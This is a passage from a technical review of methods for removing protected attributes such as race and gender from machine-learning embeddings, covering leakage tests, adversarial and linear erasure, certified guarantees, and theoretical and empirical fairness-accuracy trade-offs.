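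The tester trains an attacker to predict the attribute from the frozen encoder's embeddings, then scores it on people it hasn't seen. If the attacker does better than it could without the embeddings, the embeddings still contain information about the attribute.

The result depends on whose data the attacker is trained and tested on. Elazar and Goldberg trained most of their attackers on the same tweets as the encoder. They call this the worst case for the attacker, because the encoder had learned to hide the attribute in exactly those embeddings. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, fit the removal method on one set of people, train the attacker on another and score it on a third. They put all of a person's images in the same set, so the attacker can't succeed by recognising faces it was trained on.

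The score also needs a baseline. If the groups are equal in size, guessing is right half the time. In the Adult census data, the usual baseline is to answer "man" every time, but matching it is weak evidence of removal. Men are the majority among both the high earners and the low earners, so an attacker given only each person's income group would still answer "man" every time, even though income is informative about gender. Balancing the groups avoids this problem, and so does using the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that the attacker gives a random woman a higher score for "woman" than it gives a random man. An attacker with no information has an AUROC of 0.5.

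When the groups are balanced, an attacker's accuracy also gives a lower bound on the largest parity gap that a head on the embedding can have. The attacker is itself such a head, and if its accuracy is a, the rates at which it answers "woman" for the two groups differ by 2a − 1. An attacker that is right 56% of the time therefore has a parity gap of 12 percentage points.

A failed attack proves much less, because a better attacker might have succeeded. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* acknowledges this about its own tests, which try to recover a patient's recorded race from a language model's embeddings. It therefore uses a non-linear attacker as well as a linear one. In *InfoCensor*, Zheng and Li (2022) describe a stronger attack called de-censoring. The attacker trains a second encoder to predict the attribute, then trains a network to convert each censored embedding into the second encoder's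 embedding of the same input, and predicts the attribute from the result. The conversion can't add information, but it can make the remaining information easier to use. According to Zheng and Li, this usually beats a simple attack if the encoder under attack adds no random noise.

### Why the adversary's own score misleads

The encoder changes the embeddings whenever the adversary improves, so the adversary never finishes learning. Its accuracy only shows how well its current parameters fit embeddings that have just changed. An attacker trains a classifier on fixed embeddings and can continue until the classifier stops improving.

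For example, suppose the embedding Z is a single number, now equal to 1 for women and −1 for men. Women's embeddings used to lie above 3, and the adversary's boundary is still at 3, so it predicts "man" for everyone and is right half the time. A new attacker would put the boundary at 0 and always be right.

The adversary may also get stuck if its gradients become too small to move the boundary back. Or it may be too simple to find the information, like the linear adversary in the example of the two coin flips. Adding layers or units helps only with this last problem.

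### The tweet experiments

Elazar and Goldberg used gradient reversal to train an LSTM encoder, a network that processes a tweet word by word and outputs an embedding at the end. The adversary and the attacker had the same architecture, with one hidden layer of 300 units. The race experiments used 166,000 training tweets and 10,000 development tweets, and the gender and age experiments used a similar number from 436 users. Both datasets were balanced for the target and the attribute.

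After 50 passes through the data, with sentiment as the target, the adversary predicted race with 49.0% accuracy. A new attacker, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. The standard error with 10,000 tweets is about half a point, so the attacker's result isn't chance. On another 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training, an attacker reached 59.7%. The encoder had therefore hidden race less well in new tweets, which are what a deployed system would encounter.

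When the target was whether a tweet mentioned another user, the attacker predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, down from 71.5% without adversarial training. By the formula above, some head on that embedding has a parity gap of 26 points.

Overfitting may be the explanation, if adversarial training removed the attributes completely from the embeddings of the training tweets but not from those of new tweets. Elazar and Goldberg tested this by training attackers on 90% of the training tweets and scoring them on the other 10%. Accuracy ranged from 58.1% to 64.3%, so the training embeddings still contained information about the attributes too.

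They also tested which part of the encoder leaked race by combining the word vectors of one encoder with the recurrent layer of another. When both parts came from a well-guarded encoder, the attacker predicted race with 54.8% accuracy. Swapping in leaky word vectors raised this to 59.3%, while a leaky recurrent layer raised it to 67.8%, so most of the leakage came from the recurrent layer. Rare words also contributed, perhaps because training seldom updates their vectors. Tweets on which attackers consistently agreed contained rarer words than those on which they split evenly.

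Some people can be much more exposed than an average of 56% suggests. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times with different random seeds. For 946 of the development tweets, at least nine of the ten attackers gave the same answer, which was right for 776 (82%). The 82% figure overstates the practical risk, because an outsider would normally have only one encoder to attack, but it shows that the remaining information is spread unevenly across tweets.

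### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary in three ways. They gave it between 500 and 8,000 hidden units while keeping the attacker at 300, varied its weight λ from 0.5 to 5, and trained against several adversaries at once. The table shows the best result of each kind for each attribute, measured as the attacker's accuracy in percent.

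| Adversary used in training | Race (target: sentiment) | Gender (target: mention) | Age (target: mention) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 |
| One, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 |
| One, more units | 56.2 | 55.4 | 54.3 |
| One, λ above 1 | 57.3 | 54.9 | 53.2 |
| Five at once | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 |

The figures for larger and more heavily weighted adversaries are optimistic because they are the best of several attempts, and the best setting for one attribute was often poor for another. With 500 units in the adversary, the attacker's accuracy on age was 54.3%, but with 5,000 it was 60.2%, slightly higher than with no adversary. A λ of 5 gave the lowest leakage for age but stopped the sentiment classifier from learning anything. Using five adversaries worked fairly well throughout, but with ten the model could not learn the target task. Restarting the adversary at intervals,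 adding layers to it and combining the successful changes did not improve the results further.

The results were worse when race and sentiment were correlated in the training data. Elazar and Goldberg still trained and tested the attackers on balanced data, so detecting sentiment alone couldn't help an attacker predict race. Without an adversary, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5%. One standard adversary reduced this to 60.6%, but larger ones left it between 63.8% and 69.4%. Five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but two left it at 70.8%. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that nobody should trust the adversary's score without checking it against a separately trained attacker, preferably on unseen data.

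### The same failure in 2026

Paul, Ferrari and colleagues (2026), in *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability*, found similar leakage in a network that predicts a mouse's age from the activity of its genes. They wanted the embedding to be independent of the mouse's sex, the tissue sampled, the sequencing platform and the study that supplied the data. Only sex is a protected attribute in the usual sense, but a network can exploit the others in the same way. The data came from five public collections, and each experiment held out one or more of them for testing.

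In each training step, they updated the adversary five times to keep it strong, then updated the encoder twice to defeat it, and finally updated the age predictor. They tried adversary strengths of 0, 0.5, 1, 5, 20 and 50. With the adversary active, its loss rose and then levelled off, and its predictions became less correlated with the true attributes, which suggested that removal was working.

Paul and colleagues then trained a logistic regression to predict the attributes from the embeddings, which had 60 numbers each. They compared its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy within each category, with that of a logistic regression trained on shuffled labels. The regression trained on the real labels still recovered considerable information about the attributes. Its balanced accuracy mostly fell as the adversary's strength rose, but not steadily, and the attributes remained detectable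 even with strong adversaries.

A logistic regression can use only a weighted sum of the 60 numbers, whereas the adversary had several layers, so too little capacity is unlikely to explain what the adversary missed. Paul and colleagues suggest that part of the leakage comes from the target itself. If one study used mostly old mice, for example, an embedding that predicts age well will also help identify the study. No adversary could remove that part without making the age predictions worse.

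### Adversaries made to differ

Several adversaries may all learn to detect the same trace of the attribute. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, countered this with a penalty that grows with the overlap between the adversaries' internal representations. EMO-Debias later used the same kind of penalty for speech.

The data were tweets from the same source as Elazar and Goldberg's race experiments, with race and sentiment correlated in training but balanced in the test set. The encoder was DeepMoji, a network pretrained on more than a billion tweets and kept fixed, followed by two new layers. One set of linear attackers predicted race from the embedding, and another predicted it from only the sentiment head's output. The table shows their accuracy in percent, averaged over ten runs.

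| Training | Attacker on the embedding | Attacker on the output |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| One adversary | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three adversaries | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Three adversaries made to differ | 84.5 | 61.1 |
| Linear projection (INLP) | 66.6 | 66.2 |

Adversarial training made the output reveal less about race but hardly changed the embedding. The head had learned not to use the information about race that remained there. Making the adversaries differ from one another reduced the gaps in error rates between the two groups of authors, and results varied less between runs. But anyone who received the embedding could still predict race correctly about 85% of the time, so this approach does not guarantee that race is hidden from attackers.

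Han and colleagues partly blame the fixed encoder and recommend training the whole network against the adversary. But the fixed encoder can't be the full explanation, because iterative null-space projection (INLP) started from the same fixed DeepMoji output and cut the attacker's accuracy to 66.6%. INLP trains a linear classifier to predict race, removes the direction it uses from the embedding, and repeats. Another possible cause is the adversaries' step size, which was only a tenth of the main model's, although the adversaries trained for more epochs.

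### Limiting the information directly

Other methods avoid the adversary altogether. In 2018, Moyer and colleagues proposed minimising an upper bound on the information that an embedding contains about the attribute. Their approach relies on the identity

I(Z; A) = I(Z; X) − I(Z; X | A),

where X is the input. The encoder pays a penalty for all the information in Z. It earns a reward when a decoder can rebuild the input from Z and the true attribute. Information about gender in Z adds to the penalty but earns no reward, because the decoder already has the gender, so training pushes it out.

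An upper bound on leakage would hold against every attacker, but nobody can calculate its value here because it includes the entropy of the inputs within each group, which is unknown. Training can ignore this term because the encoder doesn't affect it, but the remaining leakage is still unknown. Zheng and Li add that the method drops the encoder's random noise at test time, which probably leaves more information in the embeddings used then than the training loss suggests.

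Their own method, InfoCensor, keeps the noise when the model is in use. They also prove what a limit on the information would guarantee. For an attribute with two equally common values and I bits of information in the embedding, every attacker satisfies

P(correct) ≤ ½ (1 + √(1 − (1 − I)²)).

If the embedding contains no information about a two-valued attribute, attackers can be right at most 50% of the time. This limit rises to 57.1% with 0.01 bits of information and 71.8% with 0.1 bits. Their limit for attributes with more values is looser. One of their experiments hides which of 22 people wrote a tweet, where guessing is right 4.5% of the time. Even if the embedding contained no information about who wrote the tweet, the formula would only guarantee that attackers are right at most 22% of the time.

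These theorems apply to any attacker, but they require the true value of I. InfoCensor estimates I during training from one batch of examples at a time, treating each group's embeddings as a mixture of normal distributions. If the estimate is too low, so is the limit calculated from it. A practical guarantee would also need an upper limit on the estimate's error.

### An exact solution for linear attackers

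Sadeghi, Yu and Boddeti (2019), in *On the Global Optima of Kernelized Adversarial Representation Learning*, make the problem exactly solvable by using a linear encoder, head and adversary with squared-error losses. The best adversary for any encoder can then be computed from a formula, so the encoder doesn't have to be trained against an adversary that is still changing.

To see how it works, suppose the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Let c_A and c_Y be their covariances with the attribute and the target. The method forms the matrix

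B = λ c_A c_Aᵀ − (1 − λ) c_Y c_Yᵀ

and builds the embedding from the eigenvectors of B that have negative eigenvalues. These are directions in which the gain in predicting the target outweighs the help to the adversary. With a single yes-or-no target, B can have only one negative eigenvalue, so the embedding is a single number. On the Adult data, the method did compress 14 features into one.

The solution comes with a lower limit on the squared error of any linear attacker. Sadeghi and colleagues calculate this limit from covariances in a sample, so it is exact for the training data but may not hold exactly for new people. A kernel version makes the encoder non-linear by first applying a fixed non-linear transformation to the inputs, but the limit still covers only attackers that are linear in the embedding. Without an approximation, the computation it requires also grows with the cube of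 the number of training examples.

They went beyond the guarantee by testing the embeddings with a two-layer neural network. It predicted gender on the Adult data with 67.4% accuracy and age group on the German credit data with 80.9%, both within 0.1 points of the baseline. The Adult result is weak evidence that gender was removed. The embedding predicted income with 84.1% accuracy, and income is a clue to gender, so the embedding still holds some information about gender that the network's accuracy can't show.

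### Linear erasure of pretrained embeddings

Many systems now use embeddings from a large pretrained model that few users can afford to retrain, so they have to remove the attribute after training. Deleting individual numbers from the embedding works poorly. *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate* (2025) tests a method called SFID, which replaces the numbers most closely associated with an attribute. Replacing 100 of the 512 numbers in a vision-language model's face embeddings lowered the accuracy of linear attackers by less than 1% for race, gender and age, leaving it far above chance. Creager and colleagues could delete just a few numbers because training had concentrated the attributes in them, while an ordinary encoder spreads the information across many more.

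Removing a direction is more effective than removing single numbers. LEACE, or least-squares concept erasure, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this in one step. For a yes-or-no attribute it replaces each embedding Z with

Z − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (Z − μ),

where μ is the average embedding and Σ is the covariance matrix. The formula rescales the embeddings so that all directions have equal variance, uses P to remove the single direction that separates the two groups' averages, and then undoes the scaling. Afterwards, the groups have the same average embedding. He and colleagues explain that this is exactly the condition under which no linear attacker can beat a constant guess, whether the attacker minimises cross-entropy or any other convex loss. Of all the linear transformations that achieve this, LEACE changes the embeddings least, as measured by squared distance.

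The guarantee is exact only for the data used to fit the transformation. In data from new people, a small difference between the group averages can remain, and it tends to be larger when the embedding has many dimensions and the fitting sample is small. A linear attacker trained and tested on the fitting data will score at chance by construction, so its score is not evidence about leakage in other data.

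LEACE's guarantee does not cover non-linear attackers. Suppose every man's embedding is 0, half of the women's are 2 and the other half are −2. The average for men already equals the average for women, so LEACE changes nothing, and an attacker that uses the distance from zero can still tell men from women every time.

Even a linear classifier can still recover the attribute from the embedding among people with the same target label. He and colleagues show this with 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The target is a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide is a chest tube, which would reveal that the patient had already received invasive treatment. A collapsed lung appears in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so the diagnosis alone predicts the tube's presence with an AUROC of 0.89.

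After LEACE, attackers that used only the embedding did worse than this. But when He and colleagues compared patients with the same diagnosis, attackers could still detect the tube, so the embedding still adds information beyond the diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the overall score could miss this. In about 80% of the pairs used to calculate that score, one patient has a collapsed lung and the other doesn't, and LEACE disturbs the ranking of those pairs. The information that remains within each diagnosis affects only the other fifth of the score.

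They tested face embeddings from four pretrained vision models on 85 pairs of CelebA labels and found the same kind of leakage. The results of the overall test differed more from those of the test within labels when the target and attribute were more strongly associated.

Their variant, TC-LEACE, makes the averages equal within each target label instead of overall. It needs both labels to fit the transformation but neither to apply it. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost under LEACE, while leakage within each diagnosis stayed within a preset margin of LEACE's. Its guarantee again covers only linear attackers and the fitting data. By design, TC-LEACE leaves the association between diagnosis and tube in the embedding, so it isn't meant to achieve demographic parity.

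### A guarantee with a stated confidence

A limit that holds on training data may fail on new people, because the encoder can overfit to the fairness requirement just as it can to the target. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* addresses this with a method called FRG. The user chooses a maximum parity gap ε and an acceptable probability of failure δ, and FRG either returns an encoder or reports that it found no solution. FRG is designed so that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no head on the returned encoder has a parity gap above ε.

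FRG sets aside part of the training data, 10% in the experiments, and trains a candidate encoder on the rest. It then freezes the encoder and trains a separate adversary to predict the attribute. As in LAFTR, the adversary is a proxy for the worst possible head. FRG links the adversary to a head's parity gap using the fact that the gap equals the absolute covariance between the head's predictions and the attribute, divided by the attribute's variance.

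The final test applies the adversary to the reserved data. FRG forms pairs of people, one from each group, and subtracts one prediction from the other. The average difference estimates the parity gap, and Student's t-test gives a confidence interval around it. If the interval extends below −ε or above ε, the candidate fails. FRG doesn't try another candidate on the same reserved data, because one would eventually pass by luck.

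In the experiments, δ was 0.1 and each method was trained on 20 random samples of three datasets. On Adult, ε ranged from 0.04 to 0.16, which for groups of equal size would cap an attacker's accuracy at 52% to 58%. FRG kept the gap within ε in at least 90% of runs and returned an encoder in at least 90%. Several older methods, including Madras and colleagues' LAFTR and the method of Gupta and colleagues, met the limit on validation data but often exceeded it on test data. Twenty runs give only a rough estimate of a 10% failure rate, but FRG clearly exceeded the limit less often than these older methods.

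The guarantee assumes that the data are drawn independently from the population in which the encoder will be used, and that there are enough data for the t-test. It also assumes the best possible adversary, which FRG only approximates with a trained network. Freezing the encoder means the adversary doesn't have to keep adapting to it, but the adversary may still be too simple or poorly trained. A stronger attacker could then find a gap larger than ε, no matter how much data was reserved. The paper considers information bounds like that of Gupta and colleagues, which wouldn't need an optimal adversary, but finds them too loose to be practical.

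An older method, FARE, limits the encoder to a finite set of embeddings. The best attack is then to guess the more common group for each embedding, so counting people in each group can replace training an adversary. In the experiments, FARE also stayed within the gaps it certified, but these were often several times larger than users wanted, and its predictions tended to be less accurate than FRG's.

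## How much accuracy must be lost in theory?

Removing the attribute completely guarantees demographic parity, and Hardt and colleagues had already pointed out that parity rules out a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) derived a lower bound on the resulting errors that holds for every method, however well the model is trained.

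### The bound and its proof

Let p₀ and p₁ be the base rates of the two groups, q₀ and q₁ the shares of each group that receive positive predictions, and E₀ and E₁ the shares with wrong predictions. Under exact demographic parity, q₀ = q₁, and the theorem is

E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|.

The proof first bounds the error rate within each group. If 60% of a group's members are truly positive but only 45% receive positive predictions, at least 15% of the group must be misclassified. Each group's error rate is therefore at least the absolute difference between its base rate and its rate of positive predictions, so |p₀ − q₀| ≤ E₀ and |p₁ − q₁| ≤ E₁.

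The rest is the triangle inequality, which holds that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Going from p₀ to p₁ by way of q₀ and q₁ gives

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − q₀| + |q₀ − q₁| + |q₁ − p₁| ≤ E₀ + |q₀ − q₁| + E₁.

Parity makes |q₀ − q₁| zero, which proves the theorem. If some parity gap Δ remains, the same line gives

E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − Δ.

Suppose the base rates are 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates sum to at least 0.3, even for a predictor with access to every true label. Such a predictor could give positive predictions to 45% of each group, wrongly rejecting 15% of the first group and wrongly accepting 15% of the second. It could also accept 60% of each, with no errors in the first group and an error rate of 0.3 in the second. At any acceptance rate, at least one group has an error rate of 0.15 or more. Allowing a parity gap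 of 0.1 lowers the minimum sum to 0.2.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version of this bound for embeddings, which replaces Δ with the largest parity gap any head could have. If the groups are the same size and the best possible attacker is right 56% of the time, that gap is 0.12. With base rates of 0.6 and 0.3, any head's error rates on the two groups must then sum to at least 0.18. Removing the attribute more thoroughly shrinks the gap and so raises this minimum.

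### Overall error when one group is small

The bound adds the two error rates without regard to group size, but overall accuracy weights them by it. The cheapest way to reach parity is then to make all the forced errors in the smaller group. If that group is a share s of the population, the overall error is at least

s (|p₀ − p₁| − Δ).

Suppose the group with a base rate of 0.3 is 10% of the population. A predictor can be right about everyone in the large group and accept 60% of the small one. It is then wrong about 30% of the small group but only 3% of the population, or 2% if the user allows a gap of 0.1. With groups of equal size, the minimum overall error rates are 15% and 10%. An overall accuracy of 97% can therefore hide a high error rate in a minority group, as Zhao and Gordon warn.

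In the CelebA test set, the rates of smiling differ by 16.2 percentage points between men and women, and men are 38.6% of the faces, so exact parity requires an overall error of at least 6.2%. Xu and colleagues' ordinary classifier already misclassified 7.0% of faces. The bound applies to the total error, not to the increase that removal causes, so it doesn't show that this classifier would have to become less accurate.

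The bound can also be far below the error of real methods. In Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on the Adult census data, the base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women. Without an adversary, the parity gap was 18.9 points and the two groups' error rates summed to 27.5%, while the bound was only 0.8%. With the most heavily weighted adversary, the gap was 2.8 points and the sum was 36.0%, while the bound was 16.9%.

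### Equalized odds and imperfect features

The bound is zero when the base rates are equal. It does not apply to equalized odds or equal opportunity, because a perfect classifier satisfies both whatever the base rates are. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that the same is true of accuracy parity, which requires equal error rates in the two groups.

Meeting those criteria can still reduce accuracy in practice, because real features rarely allow a perfect classifier. Suppose a lender serves two groups of equal size, and half of each group would repay a loan. The available features identify the repayers in the first group perfectly. In the second group, they only separate the 20% of people who have a 90% chance of repaying from the 80% who have a 40% chance. The most accurate policy approves half of the first group and a fifth of the second. It makes no errors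 in the first group and is wrong about 34% of the second.

For demographic parity, the lender must approve half of the second group too, which means approving some people with a 40% chance of repaying. Approving them is wrong 60% of the time, compared with 40% for rejecting them. The second group's error rate rises from 34% to 40%, and the overall error rate rises by three percentage points, even though the two groups have equal base rates.

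Equal opportunity costs more in this example. The lender approves every repayer in the first group, so it must approve every repayer in the second. The features can't pick them all out, so it has to approve the whole group. That group's error rate rises to 50% and the overall error by eight points. (Rejecting some of the first group's repayers instead would cost even more.)

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, attribute the trade-off in real data to this kind of difference. They measure how well the features separate positive from negative cases within each group, using Chernoff information, which approximates how small the classification error can be. If the features separate cases less well in one group, adjusting the most accurate classifier to meet a fairness criterion worsens this measure for at least one group. They also derive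 a condition under which collecting more features improves separability. In the lending example, features that identified the second group's repayers as reliably as the first's would remove the loss of accuracy.

### Is the cost real if the labels are wrong?

All of these errors are disagreements with the recorded labels. Suppose the recorded base rates are 0.6 and 0.3, but the true rate is 0.6 in both groups because the records list half of the second group's positives as negative. A classifier that predicts the truth satisfies parity but appears to misclassify 30% of the second group, exactly the minimum the bound requires. A classifier that reproduces the records appears perfect but is wrong about those same people. The theorem is valid for either set of labels, so the dispute is over which base rates to use.

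*How to be fair?* (2024) calls the trade-off between accuracy and fairness false because researchers measure both on data they assume to be biased. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) cites Wick and colleagues, who simulated fair labels for the test data and found that fairness and accuracy rose together. According to *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research* (2021), researchers studying the trade-off have paid relatively little attention to what their accuracy figures mean.

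The most precise argument on this side is a theorem in *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019). It assumes that the best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in both, so the true base rates are equal. The training data misrepresent only the disadvantaged group, which makes up a share r of the population. Each of that group's positive examples stays in the data with probability β.

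Suppose η and β are both 1/3. Two thirds of the disadvantaged people whom the best classifier would accept are truly positive. Once two thirds of the positives are missing, only 40% of those left are positive, so ordinary training learns to reject the whole group. An equal opportunity constraint prevents this, because rejecting every positive in one group would require rejecting every positive in the other, which causes too many errors if the other group is large. Blum and Stangl prove that training with this constraint finds the best classifier, given unlimited data, whenever

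(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0.

If the disadvantaged group is a quarter of the population, the left side is 0.22 and the condition holds. A longer pair of conditions applies when some positives are also mislabelled as negative.

The choice of constraint matters, though. Suppose half of each group is truly positive, but half of the disadvantaged group's positives are missing from the training data. Only a third of that group's training examples are then positive, so demographic parity rules out a perfectly correct classifier, which would accept the two groups at different rates. Equalized odds can recover the best classifier when positives are missing, but not when they are mislabelled as negative, because correct acceptances are then counted as false positives.

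In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) derived conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier from mislabelled data. Blum and Stangl's view that parity is inadequate for such data is therefore too strong. For example, mislabelling alone doesn't change who receives a positive prediction, so the best classifier still satisfies parity on the mislabelled data. Sharma and Deshpande also showed that Blum and Stangl's conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient.

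Missing positives are also an example of a correlation that exists in the training data but not where the model is used. The training base rates differ, but the bound for the real population is zero. Suppressing the correlation can then improve accuracy, as it did for Funke and colleagues' smiling classifier when they weighted rare and common combinations of gender and smiling equally.

Few real datasets have both biased labels and better ones. In *ABCFair*, Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024) used records of 856 school pupils and trained models on people's guesses of the pupils' results. Fairer models were less accurate when measured against the guesses but more accurate when measured against the pupils' actual results. The methods that did best by the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse on the actual results. The dataset is small, and Defrance and colleagues acknowledge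 that the actual results probably contain some bias too.

Even with the right labels, fairness doesn't always improve performance. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) simulates decisions in which university grades are a proxy for a person's potential. The fair policy did worse than an unfair one when judged by grades, and about as well when judged by potential.

By contrast, *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (2024) describes the trade-off between fairness and accuracy as generally accepted to be ubiquitous and treats the exceptions as isolated. It cites Menon and Williamson's 2018 result that the trade-off grows with the correlation between the protected attribute and the target. If that correlation is real and persists where the model is used, enforcing parity will reduce accuracy even after the labels are corrected. Blum and Stangl's theorem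 doesn't cover this case because it assumes equal true base rates. They defend the assumption for some settings, citing evidence that arrest rates for certain alleged crimes differ sharply between groups that commit them at similar rates.

Dutta and colleagues prove that there is always an ideal data distribution on which a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity and be as accurate as possible. But this doesn't show that any actual population has that distribution. They also assume that the labels are correct and the features are biased, so their argument for measuring accuracy on ideal data differs from the argument based on wrong labels. Anyone who dismisses the measured loss of accuracy needs evidence about the labels or the population, which a dataset with a single set of labels can't provide.

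### Estimating the best attainable trade-off

The lower bound ignores the features, so it can't show how close a method comes to the best result the data allow. In *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024) estimate two limits. The label-space trade-off is the best a predictor could do if it were given everyone's target and protected attribute, and the data-space trade-off is the best it could do from the actual inputs, such as photographs. Results between the two limits are possible only with better or additional data.

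With two groups and a yes-or-no target, the label-space limit for demographic parity follows from the formula for overall error above. For smiling in CelebA, the minimum error falls linearly from 6.2% at exact parity to zero at a gap of 16.2 percentage points. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the limit is 100% accuracy at every level of fairness, and Dehdashtian and colleagues' estimates stayed close to 100% throughout.

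Estimating the data-space limit is harder. U-FaTE does this by passing each input through a neural network and then computing an encoder from a formula. This extends the approach Sadeghi and colleagues used for linear and kernel encoders. The encoder makes the embedding depend strongly on the target and weakly on the attribute. For equalized odds, U-FaTE measures dependence on the attribute separately within each target label. Repeating the process with different weights on fairness, and training a new classifier each time, produces a curve.

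On CelebA, the task was to predict high cheekbones, and the protected attribute combined sex and age into four groups. For equal opportunity and equalized odds, the data-space estimate of accuracy was about 20 points below the label-space estimate when the fairness requirement was loose and about 40 points below when it was strict. Meeting these criteria would not reduce accuracy with perfect information, so the loss arises because the photographs contain too little information about the target once the encoder removes the attribute.

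Most existing methods fell well short of the estimated limits. The table compares ordinary adversarial training with the data-space estimate on FairFace, a set of face photographs, where sex is the target and race is the protected attribute. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Fairness measure | Adversarial accuracy | Adversarial gap | Estimated best accuracy | Estimated best gap |
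|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | 93.4 | 1.3 | 96.2 | 0.3 |
| Equalized odds | 91.6 | 3.0 | 97.9 | 1.1 |
| Demographic parity | 92.5 | 6.1 | 94.4 | 3.1 |

In the CelebA and census experiments, the results of adversarial training varied the most, but it could reach the whole range of fairness levels. Several methods that penalise dependence directly came close to the best accuracy but couldn't reach the strictest fairness levels. Dehdashtian and colleagues also tested more than 1,000 pretrained image models, and most were far from the limits.

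These estimates probably exaggerate the remaining room for improvement. U-FaTE used all the examples without holding any back for testing, so part of its advantage may come from fitting those particular faces. On the other hand, it is not guaranteed to find the optimum, and a few pretrained models did better than the estimated data-space limit. Dehdashtian and colleagues suggest that those models did better because they were trained on extra data, but an inaccurate estimate of the limit could also explain the result.

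A more recent method needs neither photographs nor a trained encoder. Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, use only each person's group and soft label, which is the probability that their true label is positive. Without a fairness requirement, the most accurate rule accepts everyone whose probability is at least 0.5. To reduce a parity gap at the smallest cost, the rule raises the threshold for the group with more acceptances and lowers it for the other. For a group that makes up a share π of the population, the threshold becomes

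1/2 ± λ/(2π),

where λ sets the strength of the correction. In the lending example, λ = 0.1 moves the thresholds to 0.6 and 0.4, the point at which the lender starts to approve people with a 40% chance of repaying. The method searches for the λ that brings the gap down to the chosen limit and calculates the error from the soft labels. Another threshold formula handles equal opportunity.

Sharma and colleagues prove that their estimates converge to the true values as the number of accurate soft labels grows. In their experiments, the estimated error was generally below that of competing methods at the same level of unfairness, including on the Adult dataset, where a logistic regression supplied the soft labels. When soft labels are estimated this way, the limit is only as reliable as the model that produced them. The optimal rule also uses each person's group. A model can't set a separate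 threshold for each group once its encoder has removed the group from the embedding, and full removal has to satisfy parity for every head rather than one. Removal may therefore reduce accuracy by more than this limit suggests.

In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) study the further error that limited data cause in linear models that must serve two groups. They define fairness as equal prediction error rather than demographic parity. Even if a designer knows which trade-off between fairness and accuracy they want, a model fitted to a sample will miss it. The gap shrinks in proportion to the inverse square roots of the group sample sizes, but the errors can fall unevenly, so one group's predictions may get worse while the other's improve. If the groups differ greatly in how their features relate to the outcome, and the designer doesn't already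 know how those features are distributed, Fallah and colleagues recommend collecting similar numbers of examples from each group.

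## How much accuracy has it cost in experiments?

Researchers measure how removing protected attributes affects accuracy by training the same network with and without removal and comparing the two on the same test set. The results range from a loss of about five percentage points to a gain of twenty. They differ partly because some studies used more skewed training data than others, and partly because the test sets contained different mixes of people.

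### Age and gender in celebrity photographs

Alvi and colleagues trained an age classifier on photographs from the film database IMDb, where the women tend to be younger than the men. They discarded images with doubtful labels, which left 60,000. The classifier chose an age band, usually five years wide, and an answer counted as correct if it was at most one band off. Their test set had equal numbers of women and men in every band, so using gender as a clue to age did not improve accuracy on it.

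Using Alvi and colleagues' confusion loss to hide gender lowered accuracy from 78.9% with the ordinary network to 78.1%. The ages predicted for women and men also became more alike. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which is zero when they are identical, fell from 0.049 to 0.027. But the accuracy gap between women and men widened slightly, because accuracy fell from 78.4% to 77.4% for women and from 79.4% to 78.9% for men.

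They then trained gender classifiers on two extremely skewed datasets, one containing only young women and older men and the other only older women and young men. A network can classify either set correctly by judging age alone. On the balanced test set, training the networks to hide age raised accuracy from 70% to 86% for the first dataset and from 62% to 82% for the second. An ordinary gender classifier trained on the full range of ages reached 99%, so hiding age recovered a little over half of the accuracy lost to the skew.

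It is surprising that removal worked at all here, because in the first training set everyone young is a woman and everyone older is a man. An embedding independent of age among those faces would contain no information about gender. Either the removal was incomplete, or the age adversary was trained on other photographs with a less extreme mix, which the method allows. Alvi and colleagues also started from a network trained to recognise faces and kept its convolutional layers fixed, so it may already have had features for gender that didn't depend on age.

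In a third experiment, they removed three attributes at once. The table shows the percentage accuracy of predicting the target and each attribute, before and after removal.

| Target | Target accuracy | Age (chance 8) | Ancestral origin (chance 25) | Gender (chance 50) | Pose (chance 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 79 → 74 | – | 83 → 25 | 99 → 56 | 66 → 24 |
| Ancestral origin | 94 → 95 | 58 → 12 | – | 99 → 51 | 56 → 25 |
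| Gender | 99 → 99 | 70 → 12 | 85 → 26 | – | 62 → 22 |
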